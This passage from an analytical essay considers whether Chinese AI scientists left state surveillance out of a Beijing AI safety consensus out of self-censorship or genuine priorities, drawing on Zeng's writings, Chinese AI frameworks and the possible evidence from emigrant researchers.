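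Zeng has addressed surveillance in his paper with Guan, in the Elders' declaration he signed and in his institute's benchmark. He has kept his institute and his place on the national committee throughout. The wording of all three texts avoids direct conflict with the Chinese state. He keeps returning to the subject, so he isn't indifferent to it, but he hasn't mentioned the police, probably because he doesn't feel entirely free to do so.

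This moderately supports the view that a sensible organiser might have anticipated refusal. By March 2024, a specialist in Chinese data policy such as Fynn Heide could have known about the 2019 principles, the academy's survey notice, the privacy law and Lao's subway essay. From these he could have predicted that a general sentence about privacy would be accepted and that an absolute ban on state surveillance would cause trouble, perhaps more from the co-host than from the scientists. None of this shows that he or anyone else made that prediction or acted on it.

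The Chinese frameworks also support a different explanation, that the Beijing drafters didn't need to give anything up to reach agreement. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote lists much like the Beijing one when they had no Western signatories to bargain with, which suggests that Chinese experts choose roughly these items unprompted. But they may do so partly because they learned long ago what not to propose.

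Chinese AI scientists who have moved abroad could help show whether their former colleagues' silence about state surveillance comes from fear or lack of interest. Fear would seem the better explanation if the emigrants began to criticise surveillance after leaving, and lack of interest if they kept writing only about deception and loss of control. The comparison would be imperfect, because emigrants may stay silent to protect relatives in China, and people who already disliked surveillance may have been more likely to leave.
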